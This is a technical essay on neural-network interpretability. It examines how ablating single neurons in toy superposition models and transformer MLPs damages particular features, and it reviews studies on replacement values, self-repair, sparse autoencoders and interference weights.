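Zeroing a unit changes all the connections between features that have weights on it, whereas this method deletes connections one by one. Because of the ReLU, the separate effects of these deletions need not add up to the effect of changing the connections together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises this objection and instead keeps a chosen set of connections while deleting all the rest. It tests this approach on a more complex model from the same work, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but could reproduce that model's behaviour consistently only by freezing the weights leading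 into the hidden layer. Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in their results.

If the comparison between seeds holds up, the spread of collateral damage may be predictable across training runs even though the particular features damaged are not. Olah and colleagues have some evidence that the data determine the sizes of the overlaps. In fully trained networks whose features were active on a quarter of inputs, the overlaps clustered at the values for a pentagon. With features active on only 0.1% of inputs, there was no clean shape, but no overlap exceeded a certain limit. Which features have which overlaps would then depend on chance, unless correlations in the data narrow the possibilities. When two groups of features never appeared together, the overlaps between the groups varied more than those within them and included large negative values.

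We can use the ten copies from the test to check whether the damage is repeatable. In each copy, we remove the direction of the same feature and list how much signal every other feature loses. If the lists match after sorting by size, the spread of losses is repeatable, and if they also match feature by feature, the same features are damaged each time. Removing a direction works better here than zeroing a unit, because unit 1 in one copy doesn't correspond to unit 1 in another.

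### Attacks on the input

Small changes to the input can exploit the same overlaps while leaving the network intact. Suppose feature i has an embedding of length 1 and we may change the input by a total length of ε. The change that moves z_i the most is proportional to row i of the overlap matrix, and it moves z_i by

ε √(Σ_j G_ij²) = ε/√D_i

If the ReLU passes the whole change, the resulting squared error in that output is ε²/D_i. This error is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

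Elhage and colleagues attacked trained models in this way, with changes up to a tenth of the average input's length, and kept the most harmful single-feature attack. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension, the reciprocal of feature dimensionality. Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

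When Gorton and Lewis used attacks that follow the gradient of the total error, vulnerability still rose with superposition, but it dipped where features formed antipodal pairs. Models with the same amount of superposition could also differ in vulnerability, and they suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps explains the difference.

These experiments are relevant to the total damage from removing a feature's direction, which also follows 1/D_i, but not to which features are damaged. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither the attacks nor the number of features per dimension, so they can't be used to identify which features a particular unit represents.

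### An informal test with ten neurons

*How a 10-Neuron Network Serves 100 Features* comes closest to the full test, because it zeroes each neuron and measures the change in every feature's error. It is an informal, undated write-up of a single trained network, so its numbers deserve less weight than those above. The network has 10 ReLU neurons and no biases, and it is trained with a fourth-power loss to output ReLU(x_i) for 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs.

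The network reads every feature at about 38% of its correct value. Each reading is a sum over ten neurons, so zeroing one neuron lowers the reading by about 0.04 on average. Zeroing a neuron raised the error by more than 0.005 for an average of 37 features. It also lowered the error of some features for every neuron, with between 4 and 12 features improving where the write-up gives a count. The sets of damaged features overlapped about as much as random sets would. For a pair of neurons, an average of 20% of the features damaged by either neuron were damaged by both, compared with an expected 23% for random sets of 37.

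The write-up claims that a neuron damages 1.5 times as many features as predicted from its weights. This ratio means little because the predicted count of 25 features is just the largest quarter of 100 weights. Counting every weight above 0.05, as the write-up does elsewhere, gives about 90 features.

It also reports that, in the intact network, a feature's error has a correlation of −0.75 with its direct weight, which links the feature's input to its own output through all ten neurons. Features with stronger direct weights therefore tend to have smaller errors. A feature's interference load, the sum of the sizes of its other weights, has a correlation of only 0.10 with the error that the direct weight doesn't explain. The load was nearly the same for every feature, so this weak correlation doesn't show that interference is harmless.

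The errors also seem to be measured only on inputs that contain the feature. A feature whose output is always 0 has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so 90 such features out of 100 would give a mean of 0.15, matching the write-up's figure for a network that ignores 90 features. If the errors are measured this way, none of these results include errors from false readings of absent features.

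The write-up never compares each feature's change in error with U_ik V_ki, the product of its output and input weights at the zeroed neuron. This comparison would need only the weights and error measurements that the experiment already produced. The network has no biases, so any mismatch would have to come from the hidden ReLU or from other active features.

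## Making the prediction for a neuron in a transformer MLP

The toy calculation needs a list of features, which nobody has for a language model. A neuron's output also passes through later layers before it affects the model's prediction. We can keep the form of the toy calculation by estimating each quantity we don't know.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers and MLP layers read from the stream and add their outputs to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability these scores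 assign to the token that actually follows.

### Replacing the toy quantities

Neuron k in an MLP has an activation h_k, which changes from token to token, and a fixed output vector u_k. The neuron adds h_k u_k to the residual stream.

To split h_k into features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its equations, which in the symbols of the toy model are

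x = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Wx + c

Here h is the vector of the layer's activations, x is the vector of feature values, and σ sets most of those values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Column W_i, rescaled to length 1, is the direction of feature i and replaces the embedding. Its entry W_ki is the feature's component on neuron k.

This works directly only if the autoencoder reconstructs the neurons' activations. Many autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream instead. The directions they learn have no coordinate for neuron k, so we have to combine each direction with the neuron's input weights to see how strongly the feature drives the neuron. A transcoder bypasses the neurons by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input through a list of sparse features. We would then have to estimate W_ki by measuring how h_k changes with feature i's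 value.

Many current models add a further complication. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

h_k = φ(gate_k) × up_k

where φ is a smoothed version of ReLU. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the gate and another adds 1.5 to the other factor. With the function φ that Llama uses, each feature alone leaves the neuron at 0, but together they raise it to 2.64. No fixed component W_ki for either feature can describe this, so the autoencoder needs a separate feature for the combination.

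| Toy model | Transformer MLP |
|---|---|
| Feature value x_i | Value of a learned feature on a token |
| Weight W_ki | Component of the feature's direction on neuron k |
| Output weights and ReLU | Output vector u_k, followed by all later layers |
| Importance I_i | Effect on next-token loss |
| Activation probability p_i | Share of tokens on which the feature is active |
| Zero | A replacement value a, which we have to choose |

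The effect on loss comes from a gradient. Let s_k be the change in loss per unit of extra activity in neuron k on a given token. It equals the inner product of u_k with the gradient of the loss at the point where the MLP adds its output to the stream. The loss here has to include later tokens as well, because attention layers can carry the neuron's output forward. Replacing h_k with a then changes the loss by approximately

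s_k (a − h_k)

If the autoencoder copies the neuron accurately, h_k is c_k + Σ_i W_ki x_i. With a = c_k, the change splits into one term per feature, and the estimated damage to feature i is

−(average of s_k W_ki x_i over tokens on which feature i is active)

Multiplying this by p_i gives the feature's contribution to the average loss. As in the toy model, the estimate leaves out what other features active at the same time add to the neuron. To include their contributions, we replace W_ki x_i with h_k − c_k.

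The weight W_ki appears twice in the toy model's lost signal, once for writing the feature and once for reading it. In a transformer MLP, the second factor is instead s_k, which depends on everything after the neuron. The angles between feature directions don't determine s_k, so even perfect knowledge of the geometry would supply only one of the two factors needed for the prediction.

### A worked estimate

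Averaging gradients over ordinary text can hide the damage. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 80%, and that token follows 80% of the time. Raising its logit by a small ε lowers the loss by 0.2ε when the token follows and raises it by 0.8ε when it doesn't. The two effects cancel when weighted by how often each happens. For a model with accurate probabilities, first-order changes in loss therefore average to zero, and the damage comes from higher-order terms that the gradient doesn't include. Scoring only tokens that the intact model predicts correctly avoids the cancellation, but it also makes any neuron that raises the model's confidence look useful.

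The numbers below are invented. They are based on this scoring method, for a case where each feature has the same value whenever it is active and no two features are active together.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component on the neuron, W_ki | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Value when active, x_i | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Activity it adds to the neuron | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Change in loss per unit of activity, s_k | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
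| Rise in loss when active | 0.040 | 0.100 | −0.018 |
| Share of scored tokens | 0.4% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Contribution to average loss | 0.00016 | 0.00005 | −0.00018 |

Feature B suffers the most damage when active, because later layers depend heavily on the neuron in those contexts. Ranking the features by W_ki² would instead put feature A first and feature B last, with a ratio of 16 to 1. Feature C does better without the neuron. The three contributions add up to only 0.00003, so someone who looked at average loss alone would conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

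We can also avoid a learned dictionary by defining the feature with pairs of prompts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) use pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron, they multiply the difference between its two activations by the gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits. This is attribution patching, a first-order estimate of what would happen if the neuron took its value from the other prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a related approach in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that about 100 MLP neurons could control a model's behavior on subject–verb agreement. These methods find the neurons that matter for one task. To list the features that depend on one neuron, we would need a set of prompt pairs for every feature we suspect.

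### Choosing the replacement value

In the ReLU-output model, a hidden unit is at 0 when no feature is active, so zeroing it removes exactly the features' contributions. A transformer neuron is at c_k when none of its features is active. If c_k is −0.1, zeroing raises the neuron by 0.1 on tokens that contain none of its features. With an invented sensitivity of 0.002 on those tokens, their loss rises by 0.0002, and because they make up nearly all of the text, this increase outweighs feature A's contribution in the example above. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states more generally that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

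Zeroing can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to remove. Ahmad and colleagues compare a neuron's activations on a true statement and a matching false one, and place any replacement value a on a scale they call the dose:

dose = 2(m − a)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron is at 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes it past the value for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of 2, which strengthens the neuron's signal for "false".

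Researchers have tried several alternatives:

| Replacement | Value given to the neuron |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | Its average activation over a set of inputs |
| Resampled | Its activation on some other input |
| Peak | Its most common activation |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a paired prompt with a different answer |

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) made an early comparison at the level of neurons in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They replaced randomly chosen neurons in attention layers rather than MLPs, because activation functions make the distributions in MLPs harder to analyze. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly after they replaced half of these neurons. RoBERTa fills in masked words, while the other two models predict the next token.

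| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Resampled (three versions) | 26.0 to 29.9 | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 |

Peak replacement did best here, but its lead over mean replacement clearly exceeded the variation between runs only for Mistral. For RoBERTa, zero replacement did better than peak replacement when 90% of neurons were replaced. Most attention neurons have activations centered near zero, which explains why zero, the mean and the peak gave similar results. The resampled values came from other text, including random characters and random tokens, so they inserted a lot of irrelevant information.

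*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that replacing a component's output does harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. The paper's optimal replacement is the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and none of them does less damage than the optimal one.

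They tested whole attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to fill in the right name. For the median component, optimal replacement did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as replacing with the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling.

Part of this pattern follows if the damage is proportional to the square of the change in activation. Replacing the activation with its mean then does damage proportional to its variance, resampling does twice as much, and zeroing does damage proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean. Li and Janson's figures imply that resampling is nearly twice as harmful as using the mean, which fits this rule. The rule also implies that the mean is the best constant, but they found a constant three times better, so the damage can't depend on the squared change alone. For a single neuron, we can find the best constant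 by trying a range of values and measuring the loss at each.

Newer work also gives no universal ranking of replacement values by the damage they cause. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task in Qwen2.5-32B, and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind. For language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zero and 6.2 with the mean. For formal reasoning tasks, the drops were 32.9, 6.2 and 8.0 points, in the same order. Counterfactual replacement does more harm because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. On the dose scale, it moves the neuron from 1 to −1, twice as far as removing the difference would.

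The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean matters more when the mean is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the damage from the two methods in five model families whose mean activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero because the mean gave more variable results in reward models, which score the answers of other models.

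The choice of replacement value also matters more when we replace more of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the three standard methods gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the parts that a prediction needed. When used to replace everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Replacing one neuron is closer to the first case, though counting surviving predictions can hide large differences in loss.

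Setting the neuron to c_k or the optimal constant is a better default than setting it to zero when testing a prediction about features. Zero is the right choice for finding out what deleting the neuron does to the model. The estimate and the measurement have to use the same replacement value.

### Errors from the feature dictionary

The calculation assigns no damage to a feature that the autoencoder has missed. We can measure how much of the neuron it leaves unexplained, because we know the neuron's true activation:

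e_k = h_k − c_k − Σ_i W_ki x_i

If e_k is large, the list of damaged features is probably too short. A small e_k does not prove that the features are right, since many sets of features can add up to the same activation. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can also produce different lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across starting points. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 smaller autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The models,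 layers and dictionary sizes differ, so these figures don't give a general rate.

The prediction for the neuron can change even when a feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues count two directions as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7. If one direction has a component of 0.4 on the neuron, a second direction at a cosine of exactly 0.7 to it could have a component anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93. If the difference between the two directions is spread evenly over thousands of neurons, the second component will be close to 0.28, which lowers W_ki by 30% and roughly halves W_ki².

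The unstable features seem to matter less for the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the autoencoder's copy of the stream and ran the rest of GPT-2 on what remained. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable features still changed the loss much less. A prediction of the total damage may therefore be more repeatable than a list of the individual features affected.

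Autoencoders can also split one feature of the network into several. If a feature splits into two that each cover half of its appearances, each half is damaged just as much when active but contributes half as much to the average loss. Both may then look minor in a ranking by average loss.

Some features need more than one direction. In an artificial dataset with known features of this kind, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered the space a feature occupied but divided it into different directions on each run. Suppose a feature occupies a plane, and one autoencoder finds two directions in it, at right angles, whose components on the neuron are 0.3 and 0.4. Another might find directions with components 0.5 and 0. The squares of the components add up to 0.25 in both cases. We should therefore add the squares over the whole plane, because a single direction can understate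 how much of the feature the neuron carries. The damage on a given token still depends on where in the plane the feature's value lies. For example, a value along the direction with component 0 loses nothing.

### The residual stream and normalisation

In the toy model, all information about a feature reaches the output through the hidden layer, but in a transformer the residual stream also carries information around the MLP. Suppose the stream already holds 6 units along a direction that later layers use, and the MLP adds 2, of which neuron k supplies 0.5. Zeroing the neuron removes a quarter of what the MLP adds but only about 6% of the total, so a prediction based on the neuron's share of the MLP's signal would greatly overstate the damage. Computing the gradient s_k with the rest of the stream in place avoids this error.

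The model's final rescaling usually reduces the damage further. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect as the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with everything after it unchanged. If nothing else responds to the removal except the final normalisation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

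where S and S′ measure the size of the residual stream before and after. Removing a component that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so S/S′ is above 1 and normalisation amplifies what remains. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A change of 2% in the size of the stream has offset 38% of the damage.

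Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one attention head in a small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough figure. Zeroing one head often raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to that logit.

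Some first-order methods leave this effect out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores MLP neurons with the normalisation factors frozen and each activation function replaced by a local straight-line approximation. Freezing the factors makes the contributions easier to add up, but it tends to overstate the damage when removing the neuron shrinks the residual stream.

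### Self-repair by later layers

Later layers can also offset the loss of a component, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer from the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit but did so less after the removal.

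A direct-effect estimate misses how later components respond to the change. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, while the direct-effect estimate is x.

They found the same kind of response after removing single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. A small number of MLP neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. The neurons involved also varied, and for one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens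 examined. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every estimate by 0.3, would therefore fail on individual tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is more regular than it looks, because the later units already oppose the signal in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons supplied more than half of the total effect on the answer. The team moved these neurons in steps between their normal activation and their activation on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much 81 later directions, including individual neurons, contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly, with a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

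Of these 68 directions, 52 worked against the original neurons and 16 reinforced them. Removing a signal that later units reinforce does more damage than its direct effect suggests, so the estimate can be too low in these cases, rather than too high as with self-repair. The ratio is weak evidence about other units, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity.

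Slopes also tended to be steeper for later directions whose input weights aligned with the original neuron's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This alignment predicts which later units respond most, but not the exact size or sign of their responses.

If later layers respond linearly, a gradient that passes through them already includes their compensation. The estimate s_k (a − h_k) then needs no separate correction for self-repair, while an estimate from direct effects does. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives two scores, one that blocks the gradient at later MLPs and one that lets it through.

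The evidence for straight lines comes from averages over hundreds of statement pairs on a single task, so it is compatible with the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens. The two studies' results differ more on normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the response in Ahmad and colleagues' audit. However, Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation for its value on another statement, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed a head's usual output.

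The responses are also linear only between the two natural activations, from a dose of 1 to a dose of −1, and they level off beyond −1. In the earlier example, where the neuron's activations were 3 and 1, zeroing it on the true statement was a dose of −2. At that dose, a gradient measured in the intact model could misjudge the compensation even if it were exact for smaller changes.

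## Measured damage in language models

A full test of the calculation would zero one MLP neuron in a language model, measure the extra error for every feature the neuron carries, and compare the results with predictions made beforehand. Existing experiments test only parts of this. Some zero neurons without predicting the damage from the weights, while others shift activations along feature directions or delete single connections.

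### Zeroing one neuron

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports one of the oldest experiments, and the one closest to the toy version. It studied seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations of a few neurons. Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost only in one context, such as French text, Go code or patent documents. One responded to the word "return" only in Go code.

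The team then fixed such a neuron at zero on every token and measured the next-token loss separately for each kind of text. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The loss in other contexts barely changed.

The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect was 40 times smaller. In the toy model, the average signal lost per hidden unit is also inversely proportional to the number of units, if the features stay the same. Two neurons are too few to show that language models follow the same rule.

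These results support the prediction that zeroing a neuron damages some features but not others. They don't test predictions made from the weights, because the team chose the neurons by their activations. Average loss can also hide damage to rare features, and the team warns that a neuron may respond to features too rare to appear in random samples.

### Neurons that many features share

The same team found a different pattern in early layers, where it searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs that contained one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly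 from every other combination the team observed.

Two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so compound words are never active together. They can interfere only when an absent phrase is falsely read as present. Storing them together therefore causes little interference, as with the toy features that never appear at the same time.

Zeroing one of the three neurons might make "social security" harder to tell apart from an unrelated phrase. In an invented example, "social security" adds 1 to each neuron, and the unrelated phrase adds 1.5 to the first neuron and nothing to the others, so the totals are 3 and 1.5. Zeroing the second neuron lowers the total for "social security" to 2, and zeroing the third as well lowers it to 1, which is less than the unrelated phrase's 1.5. The team didn't zero these neurons, so the damage remains a prediction.

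Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases. This indirectly supports another part of the toy account, in which negative biases suppress interference.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (*Signal in the Noise*, 2025) examined how a neuron's effect depends on the number of features that share it. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They grouped features with similar meanings into clusters and counted how many clusters had a connection of more than 0.2 to each neuron. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons were linked to only one or two clusters, but a few "super-neurons" were linked to over 500.

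Researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 20 and measured how far the next-token predictions moved toward the meanings of the connected clusters. Neurons with more clusters generally had larger effects. But masking the super-neurons moved the predictions less than masking neurons with fewer clusters, while amplifying the super-neurons had a far larger effect.

Part of this asymmetry arises because multiplying an activation by 20 changes it 19 times as much as zeroing it does. Upward and downward shifts have similarly unequal effects in the toy model.

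The weak effect of masking is harder to reconcile with the totals from the toy models. If the connections are components of unit-length feature directions, the squares of 500 connections above 0.2 add up to more than 20, compared with a total of 1 for a neuron that carries one feature completely. Ranking neurons by total lost signal would therefore put the super-neurons first by a wide margin.

How often the features are active could explain the difference, since a neuron can connect to hundreds of features that are rarely active. The measure could also miss damage that moves predictions toward another meaning. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the activations that the autoencoders read, which include the residual stream, so the result isn't specific to MLP neurons.

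### Pushing along an overlapping feature

In the toy model, moving the hidden layer by δ along one feature's direction changes the reading of a second feature by δ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two features' directions, if the second feature's embedding has length 1. A cosine of 0.4 should therefore give four times the effect of a cosine of 0.1. Gong and colleagues tested whether the effect grows with the cosine when the two features have unrelated meanings.

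To find such pairs, they measured similarity of meaning and interference separately. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature, and an embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors whose cosines measured similarity of meaning. The cosine between the features' directions in the language model measured interference. They paired each target feature with features from other meaning clusters, at several levels of interference. Large overlaps between directions are uncommon. In one Pythia layer, 85.5% of the cosines were below 0.1.

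Some of these pairs may be more related than they seem. The team used two AI models to review 459,229 pairs with a cosine above 0.4 and dissimilar descriptions, and at least one model flagged a plausible link in 27.7% of them. For example, a feature for playing cards overlapped with one for authors of economic studies, apparently because "Card" is also an author's surname.

The intervention added a multiple of the interfering feature's direction to the activations. The team sampled 180 target features with about 2,700 interfering features in Pythia, and 480 target features with about 7,200 interfering features in GPT-2. They tried strengths from −20 to 20 on sentences that the target feature's tokens could complete, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for a place name.

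The researchers scored the result by multiplying each possible next token's probability by its similarity to the tokens that activate the target feature most strongly, then adding up the products. The score rose more when the cosine between the two directions was larger. This held after they controlled for similarity of meaning, which supports the toy models' prediction that changing one feature affects another when their directions overlap. But they kept the best shift strength for each sentence, so the experiment measures how far a prediction can be moved, not the effect of a fixed shift.

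The effect was roughly a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 than in Pythia. Excluding targets that barely responded even to a push along their own direction narrowed the gap to about tenfold. Greater depth doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gemma-2-2B is deeper than GPT-2 but responded more. Cosines alone therefore can't predict how far the output will move.

In another experiment, the team chose the direction by taking a token that strongly activated the interfering feature and calculating the gradient for all the neurons in that layer. Pushing along this direction had about ten times the effect, but the effect no longer depended much on the cosine between the features.

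A third experiment added text before the prompt instead of changing the activations. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a token of the target type entered the 30 most likely next tokens. "Overlapping" means text that activates features with high cosine similarity to the target, and "random" is the baseline.

| Target type | Pythia-70M, overlapping | Pythia-70M, random | GPT-2 small, overlapping | GPT-2 small, random |
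|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 36.9 | 35.1 | 18.4 | 16.4 |
| Number | 35.2 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| Science | 23.1 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Person | 29.0 | 32.3 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| Animal | 28.5 | 29.8 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Emotion | 26.1 | 20.7 | 36.9 | 33.9 |
| Color | 17.9 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 36.9 |
| Time | 45.3 | 41.3 | 31.6 | 21.4 |

Text that activates an overlapping feature beat the baseline in only nine of the 16 comparisons. Text that activates the target feature succeeded between 45% and 97% of the time. A large change inside the model can therefore reveal an overlap that has little effect on ordinary text.

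### Large weights that do nothing

Two features can also have a strong connection that the model never uses. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how common this is in a one-layer transformer with 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no biases or normalisation, so they could write its connections as fixed products of matrices.

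They replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They then calculated a virtual weight, meaning the direct weight between two parts, for each pair of parts that can affect each other. For example, the virtual weight from a feature to an output token is the inner product of the feature's output direction and the vector used to compute the token's logit. This inner product is the counterpart of an entry in the overlap matrix. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters. None of them links one feature to another, because the model has only one MLP layer.

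The team gave each virtual weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they delete it, the same measure that Olah and colleagues used in their toy model. A negative value means that the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness estimates how much the deletion changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to an output token, the formula is

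effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the activity of the source (0 when the source is absent), and p is the probability the model assigns to the output token. The geometry determines w. The average depends on how often the source is active and whether the output token is plausible at those moments.

Suppose two weights have the same source, which is always active at 1. The first has size 2 and leads to a token with probability 0.0001. The second has size 0.5 and leads to a token with probability 0.2. Their effectiveness is 0.0002 and 0.02 respectively, so the smaller weight matters a hundred times more.

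In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and deleting it lowers the loss. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place, after "T".

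Size was only weakly related to helpfulness among the weights from "IN". The median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but its effectiveness was 10,000 times lower than the maximum. The largest weights can still be helpful, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they led to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

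Effectiveness gives a better ranking but doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, while those in the middle were mixed. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

The team also deleted many weights at once, starting with the least effective. The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

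| Share of virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Deleting 70% of the weights removed about 0.2% of this improvement, and deleting 85% removed about 1.4%. Deleting the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original transformer has parameters, made the predictions much worse, so the model doesn't reduce to a small set of connections. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average.

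This is evidence against predicting damage from geometry alone, because two connections of the same size can have very different effects. It doesn't contradict the full toy calculation, where frequency and importance have the same role as the average in the effectiveness formula.

Usage statistics also explain how a weight can be harmful. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, deleting a weight to an output token would raise the average loss by approximately the weight's effectiveness, which is never negative. A weight can therefore be harmful only if some of the model's probabilities are wrong. For example, any probability the model gives "utions" after "IN" is too high, so deleting the positive weight reduces the error.

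Turner and colleagues also found a case of inhibition, which the toy absolute-value networks had shown. One feature is active on newlines in code, but its direct weight from the newline token is small. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies similar input for newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other whitespace. A search for only large positive weights would miss this mechanism.

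As in the toy version of this measure, deleting one connection differs from zeroing a neuron. No single edit to the original parameters deletes only one virtual weight. The study therefore tests how to judge a connection's importance, but not which features depend on a particular neuron.

### Zeroing compared with partial suppression

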